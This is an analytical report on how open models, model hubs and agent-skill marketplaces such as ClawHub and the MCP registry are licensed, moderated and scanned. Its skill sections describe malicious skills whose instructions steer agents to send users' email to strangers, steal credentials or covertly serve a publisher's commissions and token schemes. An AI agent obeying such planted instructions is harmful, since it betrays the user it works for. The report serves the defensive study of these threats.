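### What the leading models use in 2026

By late 2026 the most prominent new licence conditions were about money. In August, Huxiu's Chinese survey *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (roughly, "Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them for free", 2026) compared the main Chinese developers' licences.

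| Model | Licence | Who needs separate permission |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI's own | Companies that sell access to models and have total revenue above $20 million a year |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | Companies that sell access to models or AI work assistants and have total revenue above $50 million a year |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's own | Companies whose products using it earn more than $20 million a year |
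| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | Nobody |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Nobody |

Z.ai also withheld the larger GLM-5.3 for two weeks because it had become better than planned at finding security flaws. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai then released the model under a licence other than MIT. Moonshot AI also uses its own licence for the newer *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

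The full licence in Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* has no list of harmful purposes. Apart from conditions about revenue and about displaying the model's name in very successful products, it only requires users to obey the law. Stallman considers a condition against fraud superfluous where fraud is already a crime. The requirement to obey the law would at least let Moonshot argue that a criminal had lost permission to use the model, but it doesn't forbid any harm that the law allows.

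Moonshot has a much better chance of enforcing its commercial terms. A large cloud company can't easily hide that it sells access to Kimi K3 and has the money to pay, and Moonshot can point to its own lost income. Huxiu cites reports that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from the model. None of the three had confirmed any terms, so the licence had led to negotiations but had not yet produced much known income.

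MiniMax went further with its video model H3 and excluded users in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea unless they obtained separate permission. The company said it excluded American users because of a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios, and European and British users mainly because of changing regulations. These restrictions protect MiniMax from legal trouble, but users elsewhere can still make fake videos that harm people in the excluded countries.

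### Do the terms reach the people who use the model?

A restriction can't influence developers who don't know about it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) selected popular models on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python programs that used them. They checked that each program called the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. They found 136,375 software repositories using 6,999 models. For each of about 362,000 links between a model and a program, they then compared the model's licence with the program's.

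In 35.5 percent of the links, the program's licence conflicted with the model's. About 85 percent of these conflicts were between a model with an AI-specific licence and a program with a permissive licence such as MIT. Only 0.4 percent of links from models with AI-specific licences led to a program with the same kind of licence. For models with strong copyleft licences, which require derived works to keep the same terms, 25.3 percent of links led to a program with a copyleft licence.

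These figures probably exaggerate how often developers break the law. Many programs download the model from Hugging Face instead of including it, and users can still read its original licence there. A developer may license her own code under MIT without claiming that the model has the same terms. The result also depends heavily on how the researchers classified AI-specific clauses. When they applied the European Union's compatibility table, which wasn't designed for such clauses, only 3.2 percent of the links conflicted.

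The study also compared licences, not what people did with the programs. Someone who uses BLOOM to summarise recipes doesn't break a ban on harmful use, even if her program has the wrong licence file. The figures do show that a developer who reads only the program's licence will usually not learn that the model has restrictions. Large companies can confuse the terms too. NVIDIA (2026) labelled Kimi K3's licence a "Modified MIT License", but Moonshot had dropped that description from the K3 licence and added stricter terms (Willison, 2026).

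### Who would sue?

Suppose a man uses Stable Diffusion on his own computer to make a sexual image of a colleague. She isn't a party to the licence, so she normally can't sue him for breaking it, though she may have claims under privacy law or laws against such images. The model's developer could sue, but it would have to find out what he had done. It would also have trouble showing that it had lost money, since the model is free to download.

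American copyright law allows damages without proof of loss if the owner registered the work in time. But the developer would have to persuade a court that the restriction concerns a right that copyright grants and that copyright protects the model. The second point is uncertain because American copyright requires a human author, and an automated training process sets a model's parameters.

There is no well-known court case over a RAIL licence's ban on harmful use. Enforcement may happen privately, but *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* describes the tools for detecting violations as "severely lacking". Projects mostly rely on automatic code scans, manual reviews and reports from other users. A scan may find that a public program uses a restricted model, but it can't detect what someone generates with the model on their own computer.

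A developer may be able to do little when someone violates its terms. In 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them from a military academy, described a military intelligence tool they had built on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta's policy forbade military use, and the company called the project unauthorised, but it couldn't take back a model the researchers had already downloaded. Days after the news came out, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, which showed that a company can waive its own restrictions for users it favours.

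### Licences as norms and as grounds for removal

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell asked whether OpenRAIL-M's drafters wanted to pursue abusers or mostly to express concern, and found the wording unclear on this point. Some supporters say lawsuits aren't the main purpose. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, calls the licences "social vehicles", and Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023), in *Stronger Together*, present them as one tool to use alongside ethical charters and technical documentation.

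If a licence forbids using a model to predict crimes, a company's lawyer could object when an employee proposes that use, before anyone builds the product. According to a reply in *Thoughts on the subject of ethical licenses*, Ehmke asked whether people would even be discussing ethics in licensing if she hadn't released the flawed first version of the Hippocratic License. She had a point about the debate, but nobody has shown that the licence changed how companies use software. Chef dropped its ICE contract after a public protest, before the licence could have had any effect.

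Licence restrictions can also help a developer get a public copy removed. If someone publishes an altered version of Stable Diffusion without the restrictions its licence requires, and advertises it for making fake nudes, the original developer can send the host a copyright complaint arguing that this person no longer has permission to distribute it. Hosts often act on such complaints before a court has ruled, as GitHub did with youtube-dl.

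However, the developer has to notice the copy and care enough to complain. The developer of an MIT-licensed model usually has no grounds to complain, because it has already given everyone permission to publish altered copies for any purpose. Hosts can also remove a model under their own content rules without waiting for its developer, so a licence is most useful when those rules don't cover the model or the host is reluctant to apply them.

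## How do model hubs decide what to host?

Model hubs such as Hugging Face and Civitai let almost anyone upload a model, so they face the same choices as PyPI and GitHub about what to keep. They can remove a model even if its licence allows every use. But hub staff often can't tell what a model will do. Civitai made its biggest policy change only after payment firms pressured it, and many of the models it removed are still available elsewhere.

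### Why a model is harder to judge than a package

A reviewer can usually read the instructions in a malicious package, but a model consists mostly of parameters, often billions of them. Nobody can tell by reading them whether the model will write hate speech or draw a particular woman. A moderator has to trust the uploader's description or run the model, and a few tests may not reveal how it responds to other prompts.

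Users can also extract parts of the training data from some models. Gorwa and Veale cite GPT-J, an open language model that memorised at least 1 percent of its training data. If a developer trains a model on illegal material, a hub may distribute that material without knowing it. Models can also produce new material, such as a real person's voice saying words she never spoke. British law on child abuse images covers data that someone can convert into an indecent "pseudo-photograph", and Gorwa and Veale think some image generators would fall under it.

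A hub could judge a model by what its developer intended, what people have done with it, or what it can do. Intention is the easiest to check because many developers advertise it, but others hide it. To judge by actual misuse, the hub would have to find out what people do on their own computers. If it judged by ability, it would have to ban most general-purpose image generators.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) tested 170 image models that their developers had advertised for purposes that hubs restrict, along with 18 of the general models they were built on. Another AI model rated how harmful the resulting images were from 1 to 5. The specialised models averaged 3.42 on prompts in their own area, while the general models averaged 3.07 across all the harmful prompts. A hub that bans only the specialised models therefore still offers general models that can make much of the same material.

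### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had hardly any rules for models when Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan in 2022. Its May 2021 terms of service banned misleading or unlawful content and let it remove anything it was concerned about, but the company had no content policy.

Kilcher had trained GPT-J further on a published collection of more than 130 million posts from one 4chan board. He then let bots running the model post on that board. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, half of them within 24 hours, according to The Gradient. Visitors to Hugging Face could download the model or try a demo on its page.

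In *Decision to Post*, a thread on the model's discussion page, the user KCramer asked Kilcher why he had let the bots post unfiltered. A doctor who researches safety objected that anyone could download the model, and suggested copying the system for sensitive medical data, in which researchers describe their project and sign an agreement before they get access. Kilcher replied by asking for one concrete harm that people couldn't already cause with GPT-J or a list of swear words.

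Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but said the model could stay if Kilcher clearly warned people about its problems and the demo was off. Delangue thought researchers could learn from the model. For example, it had beaten GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, which suggested that the test was flawed.

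Another user pointed out that turning off the demo did little about the main danger, which was that someone could download the model and generate thousands of posts automatically, as Kilcher had done. Delangue had said the company was working on a way to gate models, and several users wanted it to block GPT-4chan until this was ready. Hugging Face rushed to release the gating feature and turned it on for the model, but later blocked access completely. A staff member explained that they "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would limit the model to research.

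By then more than 1,000 users had downloaded it, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. One of them had put a copy on the Internet Archive. Nobody in the discussion replied to Kilcher with an example of someone using a downloaded copy to harass people, but the model had been public for only a few days.

### Hugging Face's rules in 2026

Hugging Face published a content policy in August 2022 that set clear rules for comments but offered only a public discussion for models. In June 2023 the company replaced this policy with one list of restrictions for everything on the site. The list included malware, harassment and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. In less clear cases, staff would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

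The Hugging Face content policy in use in August 2026 was dated April 10, 2025, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The policy bans all sexual content involving minors. It also requires uploaders to take steps in advance to reduce the risk that people will use their work to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face can remove content, suspend accounts, or "unrank" a model so that fewer people come across it. Users can complain by email.

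The company reserves the right to act against new risks that aren't on its list, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. The company can therefore respond to a new kind of abuse without first rewriting the policy, but uploaders can't know in advance what it will object to.

Reporting a model through the menu on its page starts a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Other users can add evidence, and the uploader can respond. This works reasonably well for a dispute like the one over GPT-4chan, but it is a bad way for a woman to report a model that makes pictures of her, because the report could draw more attention to the model.

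The uploader usually decides whether to gate a model. To download a gated model, people have to log in, agree to its terms and share their contact details, and the uploader can approve them automatically or one at a time. When Meta released Llama 2 on Hugging Face, only people whose email addresses Meta had approved could download it. Gorwa and Veale call gating "friction theatre" when nobody checks the contact details. Gating is also useless against a model made for abuse if the model's maker decides whether to gate it.

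Hugging Face also enforces licences, including ones less well known than the RAIL licences. In 2023 it removed a model that could apparently make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing anything a user wanted. Staff cited the licence of an underlying project, which banned political use. The company at first hid who had asked for the removal and later said it was the rightsholder. Gorwa and Veale couldn't tell whether officials had been involved. They worry that a government could use an obscure licence term to suppress satire that the hub's own rules allow.

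### Malicious model files

A model can also harm the person who downloads it, because some model files can run code. Many models are saved in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as numbers, and Python runs those instructions while it loads the file. An attacker can therefore add a command that steals passwords as soon as someone opens the model, much as npm's install scripts let malware run before a developer had used a package.

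Hugging Face developed a safer file format, safetensors, which stores a model's parameters and their labels but can't store code. Excluding code is more reliable than trying to recognise every malicious command. But many older models still use pickle, and some models come with separate Python programs, which a safe file format doesn't check. The format also doesn't change what a model generates, so a deepfake model saved as safetensors is just as dangerous to the person it depicts.

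Hugging Face also has the security company Protect AI scan models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. In April 2025 Protect AI announced that it had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. The number of actual attacks is probably much lower, because honest developers sometimes use the same functions as attackers.

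Scanners also miss some malware. In February 2025, ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner hadn't flagged. The files were damaged, so the scanner couldn't read them properly, but Python would still have run the harmful instructions near the start of each file. Hugging Face removed both models. Two cases are too few to show how much malware gets through, and no good estimate exists.

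### Deepfake models on Civitai

Most deepfake models are LoRAs, small files that adjust a larger image model to produce a particular person or style. According to guides and model descriptions collected in *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), someone can make a deepfake LoRA from about 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

The researchers found 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. One user had posted 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one.

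Hawkins and colleagues then examined 15,349 of the more popular Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from names and descriptions that about 2,080 were meant to depict real people, and 96 percent of these targeted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of them and Hugging Face 197, but the comparison is rough because the researchers used different popularity cut-offs for the two sites.

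Download figures don't show what people made with the models. About 14 percent of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", but the researchers didn't generate any images, for ethical reasons. Some users may have wanted only harmless pictures, and others may have made sexual ones with models without that tag.

Hugging Face's written rules were stricter, since they banned content published without the consent of the people it represents. The 197 models suggest that its staff mostly waited for complaints. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people on its site but did not ban models that people could download and use to make such pictures. Civitai enforced its rules on children better. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make realistic pictures of minors, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images.

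Civitai also let users post bounties, which paid others to make models and pictures for them. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 requests for deepfakes, of which 289 targeted women. Only 24 were openly sexual. Civitai was supposed to mark requests involving real people with a notice that allowed only non-sexual images, but the notice was missing from 10 of those 24 and from about 14 percent of the others. Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, yet some users kept posting them.

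### How payment firms changed the rules

404 Media had been reporting on sexual deepfakes made with Civitai's models since 2023, but the site changed much more quickly once payment firms objected. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of sexual content, including depictions of incest, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. It still allowed models of real people but made them harder to find and stopped users from earning money from them.

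This didn't satisfy the company that handled its card payments. Civitai announced that it would stop taking cards on May 23, so users could no longer buy its virtual currency or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it also banned all models designed to depict real people, citing pressure from payment firms and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

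One of the new American laws was the Take It Down Act, which the president signed that May. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But it doesn't clearly require a hub to remove a model that can make such images. The threat of losing card payments was more immediate.

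Another hub, Tensor.Art, soon restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also because of payment firms. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes both sites' changes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others in 2025 to cut off sellers of sexual deepfake tools.

Payment firms could probably do more, because many developers sell their work outside the hubs. Wang and colleagues collected 1,393 external links from model descriptions, and 43 percent led to services such as Patreon and Ko-fi, where creators charge for images or custom models. But payment firms have little reason to distinguish carefully between abuse and lawful pornography, and Tensor.Art's restrictions covered both. A developer who thinks a ban is unfair has no contract with the payment firm and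 usually no way to appeal to it.

### Where the removed models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it deleted their models. Users had already begun organising on Discord to save them, and their effort put more than 5,000 copies on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Some of the other deleted models may survive on other sites or on people's computers.

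Hugging Face was slow to respond, even though its rules already banned such models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that several prolific uploaders still had accounts, including one who mentioned the archive project in their profile. A spokesperson said the company was always working to find content that broke its guidelines and asked people to report any they knew of. Relying on reports would leave victims and journalists to find thousands of models that Civitai had already identified.

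Wang and colleagues also studied CivArchive, a site that lists models from other hubs and publishes no content rules. Of the 8,318 listings they collected, 997 were for models that Civitai had removed. CivArchive keeps few files itself. The files for 2,099 of the listed models were on Hugging Face, in 942 repositories belonging to only 424 accounts. About 80 percent of those repositories had no description or an empty one, so a moderator who searched for suspicious words would probably miss them.

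That concentration could make removal easier. Wang and colleagues suggest that hubs share hashes of models they have removed, so that another hub could recognise the same file without judging it again. The method would miss altered files, but it suits archives because their users usually want exact copies. The hubs would still need to agree on which removals to copy, since many of these models break one hub's rules but not another's.

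### Which measures reduce use?

Wang and colleagues' monthly counts are a poor test of whether Civitai's stricter rules worked. The researchers found 451 new models on Civitai in April 2025 that broke at least one major hub's rules, and 446 in May. But most of April had passed before Civitai tightened its rules, and its ban on models depicting real people came late in May. The counts also covered far more than abuse. Of the 23,947 such models they identified on eight hubs over the whole study, only 935 were for deepfakes, while 9,065 infringed intellectual property. A fair test would compare the number of new deepfake models on Civitai before and after the ban.

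Wang and colleagues also describe a "migration" to CivArchive on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai changed its rules. Most of the models CivArchive added that month arrived that day. But CivArchive copies listings from other hubs, so many of the models may have stayed on Civitai too. The timing suggests that people expected removals, but doesn't show that developers had left Civitai.

Removal probably reduces casual use, because someone who could once find thousands of celebrity models with one search on Civitai now has to know about an archive. But there are no figures on how many deepfakes people made before and after the ban.

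The evidence for milder measures is even weaker. Civitai made models of real people harder to find only about a month before it banned them, so there was little time to see an effect. Gating deters people who don't want to share their details and gives the uploader some record of who downloaded a model, but it doesn't limit what those people do with the model.

Turning off a model's demo stops people who can't run the model themselves from using it, unless another company runs it for them. Wang and colleagues found 3,928 of the models in their study on Runware, a commercial service that runs image models for its customers. A hub's decision doesn't affect Runware's customers unless Runware also removes the model.

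The hubs could measure some of these effects with their own records, for example by comparing a model's downloads in the weeks before and after they gate or hide it. Hugging Face publishes a list of removal requests from governments and companies, which had ten entries in November 2023. Neither Hugging Face nor Civitai appears to publish regular figures on how many models users report, how long staff take to act or how many models they hide from search. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a rule is ineffective or whether staff rarely enforce it.

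Banning models of particular people may also matter less as general tools improve, because an image-editing model can alter a single photograph without a LoRA of the victim. According to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, the research group AI Forensics found in July 2026 that seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face made fake nudes even when no one tried to bypass their safeguards. These tools also have many ordinary uses, so even a ban like GitHub's on software designed for sexual deepfakes might not cover them. Hugging Face could require developers to add better safeguards before it hosts their tools, but users could remove those safeguards from any model they can download.

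## How are marketplaces for agent skills and tools policed?

A person usually decides what to do with the text or pictures that a model from Hugging Face produces, but an AI agent can act on its own output, for example by running commands or sending email. Agent skills are installable packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability, such as summarising videos or tracking prices. The best-documented marketplace for them is ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent once known as Clawdbot. ClawHub scans skills much as npm scans packages, but a skill can also do harm through instructions written in ordinary language, which malware scanners are bad at judging.

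### What an agent does with a skill

*MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a skill as a text file called SKILL.md, often accompanied by small Python or JavaScript programs. The file has a name and short description, followed by instructions. An agent typically sees only the name and description at first. When a user's request matches them, it reads the instructions, follows them and runs any programs they call for. An attacker can write a description that misleads the agent into choosing the wrong skill, instructions that redirect its work, or programs that are conventional malware.

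A skill can cause harm through its instructions alone, without exploiting a software vulnerability. If a user has connected an agent to her email and installs a skill for summarising meetings, and the skill's instructions include sending each summary to a stranger, the agent may do so with the access it already has. Security researcher Ian Ahl, quoted in The Hacker News, points out that a malicious browser extension compromises one system, while a malicious skill may compromise every system for which the agent has credentials. Connecting an agent to fewer accounts reduces this risk but also makes the agent less useful.

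### How much of ClawHub was malicious?

At the start of February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. The security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills there and found that 341 (11.9 percent) were malicious. All but six seemed to come from one campaign, in which the skill's page told users to install a supposed prerequisite that was really malware. By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700 (about 7.7 percent).

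Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a higher figure from another company, Bitdefender, which classed as malicious about 17 percent of the skills it analysed in the marketplace's first few weeks. Bitdefender may not have analysed every skill, and a sample taken while one attacker was uploading heavily would give a higher share than a count of the whole marketplace. Koi's figure fell by a third in about two weeks, so the date alone could explain much of the gap. The companies may also have defined "malicious" differently.

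An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, found only 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or 1.9 percent. It may have used a stricter test, or taken place after ClawHub had removed much of the campaign. Copies also inflate the totals. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, but counted a skill again each time someone republished it under another name. VPN Central reports a count of 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts, one of which published 677. These totals therefore mostly reflect how often a few attackers uploaded the same thing.

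Koi sells security products and used its report to promote a scanner, so it had an incentive to report a large number. But it published the names of all 341 skills, which let other people check its work. There is strong evidence that ClawHub had a serious malware problem, though the evidence for the percentages is weaker.

### Scanning with VirusTotal

In February, OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would check every skill with VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. ClawHub packs each new skill into one file and looks up the file's hash in VirusTotal. If VirusTotal has no analysis of the file, ClawHub uploads it, and an AI model reads the skill's instructions and scripts together and summarises what they do. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model rates as benign, keeps suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It re-scans every active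 skill daily.

OpenClaw warned that this scanning was "not a silver bullet", because harmful instructions in plain language don't match any virus signature. The AI model can recognise some of them, but it has to infer what an agent would do after reading them. Daily re-scans help when researchers learn something new about an old file, but not when the file tells the agent to fetch further instructions from a website and the website changes.

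A scan also protects users only if they install the same file that ClawHub scanned. Until a fix in April 2026, OpenClaw could install plugins (add-ons that ClawHub also distributes) without checking that the files matched, according to *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp*, an entry in OSV's public database of flaws.

### Five skills that got through

Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. Two stole credentials, one evaded scanners to deliver malware, and two used people's agents to make money for someone else. The security company JFrog had publicly reported one of the five in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. In that case, both the scanners and the people who should have acted on the report had failed. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after hearing from Unit 42.

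Five cases show that scanners miss some malicious skills, but not how many. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against such skills, including Koi's product, so Koi and Unit 42 are not commercially independent of each other. But OpenClaw deleted all five skills, which supports the findings because it had no incentive to make its own marketplace look unsafe.

The two financial skills are the hardest for a malware scanner to catch. One offered advice on banks and brokers and required the agent to recommend products through links that earned commissions. The publisher could change the product list at any time without changing the skill. In the other, agents pooled their users' cryptocurrency to launch a new token, and the operator bought the token at the lowest price before the agents got any. Outsiders who bought it later could have mistaken the agents' activity for real demand.

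Honest skills also fetch data, recommend products and make payments. Many comparison websites earn commissions, and a user who knew about the commissions might still accept the advice. The harm comes from an agent that appears to serve its user while it serves the publisher. A scanner can't establish that by looking for forbidden code, because it depends on what the user was told and would have agreed to. ClawHub's rules do cover such cases. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans deceptive financial workflows and tools that spend money without clear human approval, but someone still has to notice that a skill breaks the rule.

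The same page allows security tools if they are for authorised use and keep a human in charge, but not tools for getting around logins. This is stricter than GitHub's policy, which allows Metasploit. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 skills that hid a malicious purpose, and classed openly offensive security tools separately because whether they are malicious depends on context. An honest label protects users less here than on GitHub, because one skill can tell an agent to install another whose label the user never reads.

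### What changed after June

On June 1, 2026, OpenClaw announced a system that checks each skill before publication. It combines VirusTotal, a search for dangerous code patterns, and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions and excessive powers. An AI agent then weighs the results and gives a verdict. Each skill also gets a card that shows who published it and what it can do.

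Of 67,453 skills, the system judged 206 malicious (0.3 percent) and 25,504 suspicious (38 percent). The malicious share can't be compared directly with February's 11.9 percent, because the new count covered only skills that were still public, and ClawHub had already removed many bad ones. Users will probably learn to ignore warnings if more than a third of skills carry one.

OpenClaw stressed that the three scanners barely agreed. This is partly because SkillSpector flagged 49 percent of all skills and only somewhat more, 63 percent, of those that VirusTotal had flagged. Yet it flagged just 14 of the 206 malicious skills, while VirusTotal flagged 150. SkillSpector seems to detect how much power a skill has, not whether its publisher is hostile. The comparison somewhat favours VirusTotal, though, because the agent that gave the verdicts had seen VirusTotal's results.

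ClawHub later separated these two questions. The rules in OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, as they stood in September, give each skill a risk level for how much power it has and an audit status for how cautious a user should be. The audit mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested powers and contents are consistent with each other. By then, ClawHub had also added a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent.

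Scanners still miss things. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR got a harmless test skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. In August, the security company Zenity Labs described attackers who cloned skills and later added credential-stealing code, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but publishers can inflate download counts, and many downloads may have come before the malicious code was added.

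OpenClaw has also released its scanning system as a tool that anyone can run, with a setting that matches ClawHub's, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev. Publishers can use it to fix problems before they upload a skill, and other marketplaces can adopt it, but attackers can also use it to test a skill privately until it passes.

### The Model Context Protocol registry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the Agentic AI Foundation now owns, connects agents to tools, such as a calendar the agent can read, through programs called MCP servers. The project launched an official registry of these servers as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The registry does far less checking than ClawHub, because it stores only each server's name, description and location. The code is on npm, PyPI or a similar service, or runs on the publisher's own computers.

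Anyone may list a server in the MCP Registry if the public can install or connect to it. The registry verifies only that publishers own the names they use, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. For example, a publisher must log in to GitHub as domdomegg to use a name that begins with io.github.domdomegg, and a company must prove that it controls its web domain. The registry relies on package registries and the marketplaces that copy its listings to scan for security problems. This leaves a gap for servers that run on the publisher's computers, because there is no package to scan and the publisher can change what the server does at any time.

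The registry's maintainers remove entries by hand. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* covers malware "regardless of intentions", illegal content (which it defines to include hacking tools), spam and servers that don't work. Servers with security flaws may stay. The policy tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". When the maintainers remove a server, they mark it as deleted but normally leave its description available, and each marketplace then has to drop its own copy. The deletion mark is an improvement over PyPI, whose mirrors receive no such notice, but it helps only marketplaces that check for it.

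Anthropic reviews each submission to its own directories of skills and MCP servers before listing it, and continues to review it afterwards. This should keep out more bad entries than listing submissions without prior review, but it takes staff time and lets one company decide which tools its users can easily find.

### Which registry safeguards carry over?

Verifying publishers' names works as well for agents as for packages. ClawHub lacked such a check in June 2026, when a researcher at Manifold Security found that unrelated accounts owned 23 plugins under its official @openclaw and @clawhub names (Help Net Security, *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*). The plugins' code wasn't malicious, but users had reason to think that OpenClaw had written it. Manifold reported the plugins on June 17, and within two days ClawHub had unlisted all of them and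 set up a process for disputes over names (dates from HEAL Security). The MCP registry's check would have blocked these names from the start, but it would not have stopped a dishonest publisher who used their own name, such as the one behind the financial adviser.

It also doesn't protect against someone who takes over a real publisher's releases. In September, attackers released malicious versions of two packages from the company MemTensor, an OpenClaw plugin on npm and a related package on PyPI. When The Hacker News published *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), PyPI had quarantined its package, but the malicious npm versions were still available. An agent's safety can therefore depend on registries that its marketplace doesn't control.

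ClawHub can also quarantine a skill or hide it during an investigation, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. It warns publishers whose activity looks abusive and may ban them automatically if the activity continues. Publishers can appeal. Quarantine can't undo what a skill has already done. Unit 42 found that some of the early malware kept running after users removed the skill.

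As with packages, a cooldown helps only if someone detects the malware quickly, so it would not have protected anyone from the skill that was still available two months after JFrog's report. It also doesn't help when a skill fetches new instructions from a website, because there is no new version for the user's installer to delay. A marketplace could require skills to include all their instructions in the package, so that every change would be a new release the marketplace could scan and delay. Skills that need live data, such as prices, would still have to fetch it, and an attacker could hide instructions in the data.

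### Permissions and isolation

A skill's publisher can declare which tools it needs, much as a phone app asks for access to the camera. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) found that only about one in eight listings with readable metadata approved any tool in advance, so the declaration is little help in judging what most skills can do. The study also found that among the skills that could do the most damage, benign ones outnumbered those flagged as threats by four to one. A marketplace that checks only for hostile publishers will approve a badly written skill that can delete a company's files.

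Declarations protect people only if the agent's software enforces them. If the declaration for a video-summarising skill lists only internet access, the software should block the skill from reading saved passwords, even if its instructions call for it. The software can do this by running the skill in a sandbox, a closed environment with access to only some files and services. In February 2026, researchers at HiddenLayer warned that OpenClaw gave full access to the computer unless users turned its sandbox on. That may have changed. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that version 2.0 revised how OpenClaw handles skills and security in September. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which ara.so's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* describes as an early version, runs OpenClaw under written rules about which files and network connections it may use.

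Isolation works best when a skill needs little access. A skill that organises email has to read private messages, so a sandbox can't block that access, but it can stop the skill from sending the messages to an unknown website. Requiring the user to approve every payment could have stopped the token scheme from taking money unnoticed. It would have done little about the financial adviser, because users could have approved every purchase without knowing that someone earned a commission on it.

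## What can the makers of an open model do before release, and what is left afterwards?

A marketplace can delete a bad skill, and an agent's software can limit what the skill does. The maker of an open-weight model loses nearly all such control once other people have downloaded the files. Before then, the maker can test the model, remove hazardous material from the training data, or release the model in stages. Afterwards, the maker can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch to it.

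### Testing what other people could turn it into

A company that runs a model on its own servers can test it with its safeguards on. The developer of an open model also has to estimate what the model could do after someone has deliberately retrained it to cause harm, because anyone who has the parameters can train the safeguards away.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking and to refuse nothing. The copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. Such a test gives only a lower limit on how capable the model can be made, since outsiders may later find better ways to train it.

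Government institutes also test open models, but often after release. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation finished its assessment on July 8. The center judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the same result on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute put the overall gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. Defenders can learn from such findings how long they have to prepare, but the findings come too late to change the decision to release.

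### Removing hazardous training data

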